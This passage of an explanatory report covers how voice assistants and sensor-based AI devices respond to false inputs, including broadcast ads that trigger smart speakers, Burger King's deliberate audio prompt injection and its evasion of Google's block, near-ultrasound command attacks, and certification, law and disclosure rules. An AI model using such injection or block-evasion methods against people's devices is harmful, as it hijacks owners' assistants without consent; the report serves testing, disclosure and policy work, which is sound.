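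The Echo set to wake on "computer" also missed most uses of the word, waking on only 12 of the 60 in the subtitles. This may be deliberate, because characters in a drama who talk about a computer are not addressing the device. The same behaviour would be a nuisance if it made the Echo ignore a real request.

### Newer assistants

Both studies predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. No comparable count seems to exist for them or for the current Siri, so the 2020 rates describe only earlier versions of these assistants.

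The newest evidence from a working product is Samsung's *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), which used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Human reviewers judged 1,309 of them (36%) to be unintentional. Exactly 100 of the intentional requests had clean audio and exactly 100 had bad audio, which suggests that the interactions were selected for the test, so the 36% should not be read as the share of all activations that are accidental.

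The results show that unintentional activations are hard to catch once the assistant has transcribed the speech. At a middle setting, a language model caught 25% of them and wrongly blocked 11% of genuine requests that had some flaw, such as background noise. The team then added a memory of past mistakes, which the system infers when a user says "stop", falls silent or repeats a request. With this memory, the model caught 41% of unintentional activations and wrongly blocked 6.5% of the flawed but genuine requests.

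A television in the room still increases false triggers in newer designs. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a detector meant to distinguish speech addressed to a device from other talk. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% in ordinary conditions and 7.8% with a television on. This is again a test of a proposed design, so it gives no rate for products in people's homes.

### Broadcasts that gave orders

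Television broadcasts can also contain the real wake word, in which case the speaker detects the word correctly but responds to someone who is not its user. PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list* describes a case from January 2017, in which a news anchor told the story of a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and several viewers' Echo speakers also began to order one. The next month, viewers reported on Twitter that Google's own commercial had activated their Google Home speakers (Reisinger, 2017, *Google Home's Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity*).

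In April 2017 Burger King deliberately set off Google's speakers in viewers' homes by ending a 15-second commercial with the wake phrase and a question about its Whopper burger. The speakers read out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*, it was probably the first commercial made to set off such devices. Fortune (2017) reports that the company had first replaced the article's text with advertising copy, and that pranksters then rewrote it to include rat among the ingredients. Google quickly blocked the commercial, but Burger King got round the block with slightly different versions.

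The Burger King incident was audio prompt injection outside a laboratory, and it used ordinary speech that took no computation to produce. It also had a second stage, because strangers controlled the text that the smart speaker read aloud. The harm was small, but Burger King changed its input as soon as a defence appeared. Most laboratory tests of defences do not include an attacker who adapts in this way.

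In October 2017 a commercial for the Echo Dot, in which a man reorders cat food, made a viewer's Echo start the same order. Amazon told the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, that it marks its commercials so that they do not trigger customers' devices. The marking failed in this case, but as a fallback, Amazon would have cancelled the order automatically unless the customer confirmed it. The customer had in fact cancelled it straight away, and the regulator rejected the complaint.

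The ruling relied on Amazon's account of the confirmation step. That step works against a commercial that says nothing more, but Esposito's recordings later got past it with a spoken "yes". The regulator also had very little evidence. According to The Drum's *Amazon TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018), the ruling was the first of its kind and came from a single complaint. Amazon could presumably have counted the other Echo speakers that started an order for cat food that evening, but the ruling gives no number.

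Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, short summaries of a recording that software can compare quickly, to keep broadcasts from activating its devices. Fortune (2018) reports that before a large event such as the Super Bowl, Amazon prepares its devices to ignore the commercials it knows about. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 fingerprints, and Amazon replaced most of them about once a week. For live television, Amazon's servers detect sudden peaks of activations with the same fingerprint and send the devices a signal to stop. An attacker who plays a sound in one home produces no such peak, so this defence is much better suited to accidental activations by national television than to targeted attacks.

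Newer devices can also respond to a wake phrase meant for another device. During a Meta demonstration in September 2025, a chef on stage said the wake phrase for Live AI, a feature of the company's Ray-Ban glasses. TechRadar reports that Meta's Andrew Bosworth later said this had started the feature on every pair in the building. The traffic overloaded the company's server, and the demonstration failed. Rehearsals had gone smoothly because far fewer pairs were in the room.

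### The Apple and Google settlements

Accidental recordings led to large class actions against Apple and Google, and both ended without a trial. In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement for owners of Siri devices whose private conversations Apple had obtained through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Apple did not acknowledge wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News.

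Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a judge approved a $68 million settlement in a seven-year case against Google on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices recorded people who had neither said the wake phrase nor pressed a button, and that outside contractors received some of the recordings. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users also complained of advertisements that followed these "false accepts". Google denied wrongdoing.

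The settlements are weak evidence of how often devices wake by accident. A judge who approves a settlement decides whether its terms are fair, not how many recordings the company made. About 1.49 million people claimed money from Google, but some of them qualified by buying a Google device. Those buyers' expected payments are $18 to $56, compared with $2 to $10 for people in the privacy group. The court had earlier refused to let users with accidental recordings sue as a class, and allowed the class only for the settlement.

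According to Consumer Reports, people claiming payment from Apple had to attest to an unintended activation during a private conversation. They were recalling events from up to ten years earlier and could receive up to $20 per device, while people who never noticed an activation had nothing to attest to. The number of claims could therefore be too high or too low.

### Demonstrations counted as incidents

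Incident databases can include tests as well as real attacks. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and labels the events as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it could. It lists two of the tests described earlier as incidents. Its entry on the AudioHijack laboratory study cites "direct harm", although the researchers attacked models in their own experiments and no owner lost anything. *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos*, its entry on the phone tests by Which?, describes "a realized harm scenario", but the testers had unlocked phones that Which? had bought.

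An AI system wrote the reasons for both labels, and the monitor warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views. The findings are serious, but "hazard" would have been the better label for both, because a reader who counts incidents will assume that somebody was harmed.

The difference becomes clear if the same questions are put to all the events in this area.

| Event | Deliberate? | Outside a test? | Documented effect on owners |
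|---|---|---|---|
| News story about a dollhouse, 2017 | No | Yes | Speakers began unwanted orders |
| Burger King commercial, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Speakers read out an advertisement |
| Cat food commercial, 2017 | No | Yes | One order, which the customer cancelled |
| Meta demonstration, 2025 | No | Yes | An AI feature started on the audience's glasses |
| AudioHijack, 2026 | Yes | No | None |
| Which? photograph tests, 2022–2026 | Yes | No | None |

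A tally would give each row the same weight. It would count the Which? tests once, although they found 133 vulnerable phones, and the cat food incident once, although nobody outside Amazon knows how many speakers responded. The monitor works from news articles, so it is more likely to include a study with a good press release than a burglary in which nobody suspected that the camera had played a part.

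### Real attacks and missing reports

The Burger King commercial is the only case in this table that was both deliberate and outside a test, and its purpose was publicity. None of the studies, rulings and news reports above documents a thief unlocking a phone with a photograph or a criminal using hidden sound to control someone's assistant. Such cases may still exist, because the most serious failures are also the hardest to notice.

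The owner of a stolen phone has no reason to suspect the face lock. Most people who hear an assistant behave oddly blame an ordinary fault, as five of the six participants did in Esposito's household test. A camera that misses a burglar sends no alert, so the owner may have only the burglary to report.

Suppose that each attack has a probability q of becoming a public report. The chance of seeing no reports after N attacks is

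(1 − q)^N

If half of all attacks became public, the chance that five attacks would produce no reports is only about 3%, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that attacks are very rare. If only one in 1,000 became public, there could be about 3,000 attacks before the chance of no reports fell to 5%. Nobody has measured q, the share of attacks that become public, for spoofed sensors or hidden audio, and it probably differs greatly between a speaker that orders cat food aloud and a phone that unlocks silently.

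Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of devices exposed and how long they were in use, and manufacturers can best supply both. Samsung's researchers could automatically extract cancellations and rejections such as "I didn't ask you" from the assistant's logs. If a company published how many activations per thousand its users cancel, that would give a rough rate for the accidental activations people notice. The rate would not include a command that the assistant carried out quietly while the owner was in another room.

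## What certificates, laws and disclosure cover

Few buyers can read a manufacturer's logs or run their own tests, so many look for a safety mark instead. UL Solutions, a testing company whose mark appears on many electrical goods, now offers one for AI products. It published the safety criteria, UL 3115, on 31 October 2025 as an Outline of Investigation, the type of document it uses for new technologies that lack an established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025).

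### What UL 3115 asks

UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* sorts the certification criteria into three groups. The technical group covers robustness, reliability, risk management and safety functions that depend on AI. The ethical group covers bias and data protection, and the governance group covers data collection, record-keeping and management of the product over its lifetime. UL also considers whether people can override the system. Its examples of products it could certify include circuit breakers, heating controls, object recognition and customer-service chatbots.

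UL intends the outline to be used alongside product-specific standards, so an oven maker would still have to pass the electronic-fault tests for household appliances. Those tests do not cover false detections, such as a hot-water bottle being detected as a cook, so both assessments might miss this failure unless somebody thought to ask about it.

The first certificates, in March 2026, went to the solar company Qcells and to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* describes Omniconn's software, which manages large buildings. It collects readings from temperature sensors, energy meters and fire panels, then recommends changes that an operator can approve or decline. UL assessed the software's reliability, explanations, human oversight and cybersecurity, but the account mentions no test with a false sensor reading.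 The operator provides some fallback, but has little reason to suspect the thermometer when a recommendation to cool one floor looks plausible.

### A certificate based on documents

In May 2026 UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that the service ran "entirely through document review" and that no physical testing was taking place. Customers submit documents showing how they built their AI systems and products. In the same interview, UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), Slone also said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with his first statement.

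UL's other descriptions don't settle the matter. The Omniconn account lists "targeted technical examination" besides document review, and UL's contract terms allow for code review and product demonstrations. Perhaps UL watches a demonstration or checks the customer's own test results and counts that as testing. None of these descriptions mentions UL staff presenting a false stimulus to a sensor. But the headline on UL's announcement of the first certificates calls the programme an "AI Safety Testing Service", which a buyer could reasonably take to mean laboratory testing.

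This does not appear to have changed since May. UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), from July, describes UL 3115 as a way to evaluate how AI behaves in real-world conditions but announces no physical tests. In September, Slone (2026) discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* why AI needs to be evaluated more than once, and the episode's description mentions no new test method either.

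UL has a reasonable case for starting with documents. AI products change with updates, so a laboratory result for one version may soon be out of date, which is why Slone stresses monitoring and recertification. UL can also revise an outline faster than a full standard. Some of what it assesses, such as who is responsible for a risk decision, is found mainly in documents. Omniconn reports that the review made it write down who is responsible for those decisions and how it tells operators about the AI's limitations. Slone says the certificate means only that the product met defined requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use, and that the product may still carry risks.

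But a reviewer sees only the tests that the maker chose to run. Suppose an oven maker's file reports 50 runs in an empty kitchen without a phantom cook. The reviewer can calculate the highest true rate that fits this result at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

If none of the 50 runs included a hot-water bottle, that figure does not apply to hot-water bottles, and 5,000 more runs of the same kind would not help. The maker may also be unaware of a flaw in a part it bought. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found weaknesses in thermal cameras' own processing, where a company that builds the camera into its product would probably never look.

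A certifier could close much of this gap without a large laboratory. Euro NCAP also starts with the maker's written answers, but then covers the car's sensors to check those answers. UL could buy a retail unit and repeat a few of the maker's tests, plus one or two the maker had not thought of.

### What the certificate applies to

UL Solutions advertises the service for AI embedded in physical products, but its *Service Terms* (2026) limit the certificate to the software or digital product assessed, not other products that contain it. If an oven maker bought a certified person-detection model, the oven itself would have no AI safety certificate. Yet a lens, a grease filter or a change in how the oven scales its temperature map could alter the model's input.

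The certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance to confirm that the maker's procedures still keep the product within the requirements. The maker must tell UL about every change to the product and any substantial hazard it learns of, and keep a record of complaints. If it fails to report a change, the certificate becomes invalid. These duties are useful for frequently updated products, but they rely on the maker recognising when a false input caused a complaint, and an owner may report that the oven stayed on without mentioning the hot-water bottle.

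UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* notes that NIST's AI risk framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard apply to organisations, while UL 3115 applies to a product. The maker remains responsible for the design in any case.

### The ASTM guide for connected products

ASTM International, another standards organisation, has a guide called F3463 for consumer products that connect to a network. A revision announced in January 2025 added guidance on AI (ASTM, 2025). Travis Norton, an ASTM member, said that consumer products with AI should be assessed for safety before they go on sale, and named malfunctions, user misunderstanding and cybersecurity weaknesses as possible causes of accidents. Outside assessors can use the guide to check that they have covered the right tests, and regulators can use it when they investigate an incident.

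The current edition of ASTM's seven-page *Standard Guide for Ensuring the Safety of Connected Consumer Products* (2026) covers toys, door locks, security cameras, appliances and home assistants, but only where the danger is physical injury or illness. It applies to an oven that stays on and starts a fire, but not to a speaker that records a private conversation, and probably not to a phone that unlocks when shown a photograph. The guide mainly addresses hazards caused by connectivity, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that misreads its own sensor.

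The guide is more specific about fallback than UL's public description of UL 3115. ASTM's *Revision of F3463-24* explains that the new provisions should keep essential safety functions working when the connection fails and make the product notify its user. A tester could check this by switching off the router, but that would not show how the product handles a false reading that arrives over a working connection. The guide is voluntary, and its published scope does not mention tests with false sensor inputs.

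### What the law requires

None of the main laws for household devices names such tests as a duty.

| Law | Devices it reaches | Start of duties | Duty to test with false sensor inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "High-risk" AI only | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not by name, though makers have to deal with manipulated inputs |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Not by name, though regular security tests are compulsory |
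| UK product security regime | Consumer connected products | 29 April 2024 | None |
| US federal law | No general AI or sensor rule for consumer products | – | None |

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to covering false inputs. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, makers also need measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The resilience duty could cover a hot-water bottle left on a chair by accident, and the duty on attacks could cover a heated dummy placed there on purpose.

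The article sets no attack success rate or test procedure. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but the maker chooses them. Harmonised European standards are meant to supply the detail, and a product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Non-binding guidance on test methods is available. For example, KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, lists a February 2025 ETSI technical report on testing machine-learning systems.

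Few of the devices discussed so far count as high-risk, which is the larger limitation. AI in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, the product falls under one of the listed EU safety laws, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law on gas appliances is on the list and normally requires such an assessment, so a person detector that shuts off a gas oven would probably qualify. The EU's low-voltage law, which covers ordinary electric ovens, is not on the list. Adding Wi-Fi brings an oven under the radio equipment law, which is listed, but manufacturers can usually assess safety themselves under that law. Article 15 would therefore probably not cover the same detector in an electric oven, although the fire risk is much the same.

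A separate list covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and remote biometric identification. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone. Ordinary voice assistants and home security cameras are not on it either.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

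The Cyber Resilience Act covers many more household devices. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Attacks that use hidden sound or spoofed sensors seldom leave such evidence, so the rule may produce few reports about them.

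From December 2027, makers will also have to test product security regularly, fix flaws without delay and run a policy for handling outside reports. They must protect commands from manipulation that the user did not authorise, which could arguably cover speech injected into a voice assistant. Smart home assistants, security cameras and smart locks are in a stricter category and need an outside assessment unless the maker fully applies a suitable standard. Because the Act is about cybersecurity, it may cover an attack with a heated dummy but not an accident such as a forgotten hot-water bottle. For such accidents, general EU product safety law requires makers to analyse risks, including those from learning functions, but does not prescribe a test.

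Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime mainly requires makers of connected products to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. It applies whether or not a product contains AI. This avoids one difficulty, because people often confuse AI with "smart" and "connected", according to a study for the UK Government. A separate 2025 act gives ministers wide powers to make new product rules, which could in principle include sensor tests.

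In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission relies heavily on voluntary standards and incident reports. Companies must promptly tell the commission if they learn that a product could create a substantial hazard, so a known danger, rather than a test, normally triggers the duty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has set up the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary cybersecurity label for connected devices. Some states have their own rules, such as California's requirement for "reasonable" security features.

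### From private notice to publication

Since the law seldom requires these tests, makers often learn about a weakness from outsiders. In coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, commonly 90 days, and then publishes. Without a deadline, the maker could delay for years, but if the tester publishes immediately, attackers learn of the flaw before owners can install an update.

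Manufacturers' responses to flaw reports vary widely. Amazon partly blocked the Echo's self-command attack after Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) reported the flaw in *Alexa versus Alexa*. Wyze fixed its camera flaw, but the exoskeleton maker in the robot study refused to accept any reports. The UK regime would not allow such a refusal for a consumer product within its scope, and neither will the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027.

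A weakness in a sensor is often harder to fix than a software bug. An update can't change a microphone's physical response, and replacing the part is rarely worthwhile in a cheap speaker. Publishing the weakness may then be the only way to help existing owners, who can at least move the device or turn off purchases.

### The case of CVE-2023-33248

Disclosure can be untidy, as it was for the near-ultrasound flaw in the Amazon Echo Dot. The attack uses sounds close to the upper limit of human hearing, which most adults miss but an ordinary loudspeaker can play. The University of Texas at San Antonio publicised the work of three researchers on the attack in *Uncovering the unheard* (2023) on 20 March 2023. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) demonstrated the attack at a conference that summer and proposed a defence.

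On 24 May the flaw received an entry in the public CVE catalogue, which numbers known vulnerabilities. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023) states that second- and third-generation Echo Dots running one version of the Alexa software may accept commands between 16 and 22 kilohertz, and that "a substantial fraction" of these commands succeed. It adds that authorised users essentially never speak at those frequencies. A speaker that could still measure those frequencies could therefore reject such commands while rarely rejecting genuine ones.

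CE Pro's *Voice Assistants Susceptible to ‘Silent’ Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* (2023) reports that Forrest McKee and David Noever, researchers at the engineering company PeopleTec, tried 50 near-ultrasonic sounds on voice assistants. The assistants acknowledged 86% and carried out 58%, presumably 43 and 29 of the 50. The 95% interval around 58% runs from about 44% to 72%. The assistants carried out every command in its ordinary, unprocessed form, so the wording does not explain the failures.

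### How the flaw got its score

The full record, in GCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), gives the flaw a severity of 7.6 out of 10, which counts as high. The score comes from a standard formula that turns a few multiple-choice answers into numbers:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity (unauthorised changes) and availability. AV is where the attacker has to be, AC is how complex the attack is, PR is what access rights it needs, and UI is whether somebody else has to do something first. For this flaw,

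impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.45

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.07

The sum is 7.52, which the rules round up to 7.6.

The precision is misleading, because the formula was designed for computer networks and some of its options don't fit attacks that use sound well. The assessors put the attacker on an "adjacent network", a category meant for connections such as Bluetooth or shared Wi-Fi. If they had chosen "network", because an online video could carry the sound, the score would be 8.3. With "physical", it would be 6.2, a medium rating. They also rated the effect on availability as high, as if the attacker could disable the speaker completely. Without that effect, the score would be 6.3.

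The formula has no term for how often the attack works, so success rates of 58% and 5% could give the same score. This omission also helps explain how Amazon could rate the flaw Esposito found as medium while the national database rated it 9.8.

In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation of the near-ultrasound flaw as "none". That seems too low, even if no criminal has used the attack, because the agency's scale has a separate value for flaws with a public proof of concept, and the same record tags three of its references as exploits. GCVE also lists a May 2026 forecast of a 0.66% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts normally cover the following 30 days and depend largely on signs of attack in network traffic, which a sound played in a living room may not produce.

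### What the record leaves open

*Acoustic Cybersecurity* (McKee and Noever, 2023) described the flaw as unpatched late that year. The CVE record lists six references, none of them an advisory from Amazon. It gives no fixed version and no date for a private notice. Amazon may have replied or changed the software without a public statement, but an owner cannot tell from the record.

The number of devices at risk is equally uncertain. McKee and Noever put it at about 8 billion, which is close to a forecast for all the voice assistants in the world, but the CVE entry covers two generations of the Echo Dot with one software version. They also demonstrated the attack on several other products, but a few demonstrations cannot support a figure in the billions.

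They also filed their finding in the FCC's proceeding on the Cyber Trust Mark and asked the agency to bring the industry together to address the problem. This was sensible, because a label based only on password and update checks would miss the flaw.

### What a useful report contains

The CVE entry gives a software version but not the number of attempts, the distance, the loudness or a control, so someone with a current Echo could not repeat the test from the entry alone. The table lists what a report on a false-input test needs to include and why, based mostly on the tests described earlier.

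| Detail | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, hardware generation, firmware version and test date | Assistants also change on the maker's servers, so the same speaker may behave differently a month later |
| Settings | Some phones in the 2019 Dutch tests opened to a photograph only with certain settings |
| Kind of false input and where it enters | A sound supplied as a file may fail when played in a room |
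| Attempts and successes, for each person and each unit | Ten successes on one face mean something different from one success on each of ten |
| Time between attempts | An Echo stopped recognising some voices after hearing them too often |
| Distance, angle, light, temperature and background noise | Success on the voice agents fell from 69% to 28% when the source moved to the side |
| Control runs with genuine and unaltered inputs | A blank board accounted for almost half of the light-bulb pattern's effect |
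| Fallback, including warnings, delay and recovery | A device that shuts down silently may look the same in the results as one that asks for help |

The number of attempts matters particularly when a tester wants to check a fix. Suppose that an attack works 6 times in 10 before an update and 3 times in 10 afterwards. With success rates p₁ and p₂ and n attempts each time, the standard error of the difference is

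√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √(0.024 + 0.021) ≈ 0.21

The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from −12 to 72 percentage points, so the update may have done nothing. With 100 attempts each time and the same rates, the interval is 17 to 43 points, so the tester can be fairly confident that the update helped.

Test details that help another laboratory can also help an attacker. A tester can publish the physical principle, the conditions and the results, and share the exact sounds or images only with the maker and other laboratories. This slows independent checks but still lets readers compare products.

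### Legal risks for testers

Holding a photograph in front of one's own phone carries little legal risk. The risk is greater when a test involves taking apart protected software, sending false commands to a company's servers, recording bystanders or transmitting radio interference. A company's terms of service may also forbid testing that the criminal law allows.

In the United States, the main concerns are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue and states can still prosecute. The copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, which comes up for renewal every three years. In 2024 the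 government declined to add an exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. A tester who opens a camera's software to look for a security flaw therefore has stronger legal protection than one who opens it to check whether the camera fails to detect people with dark skin.

British law has given researchers less protection. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for good-faith research, and a minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. In 2013 the High Court in London also granted Volkswagen's request to stop a university team from publishing weaknesses in a car immobiliser, and the paper did not appear until 2015.

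EU countries differ in how they treat researchers who look for flaws without permission. Belgium protects them if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. Elsewhere in the EU, a tester may have to rely on a prosecutor's discretion.

Many makers promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of their vulnerability programme. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, and the rules often exclude physical attacks or forbid testers to discuss their findings until the maker agrees to publication. Testers under contract to the maker have the strongest permission, but the contract may let the maker decide whether anyone else sees the results.
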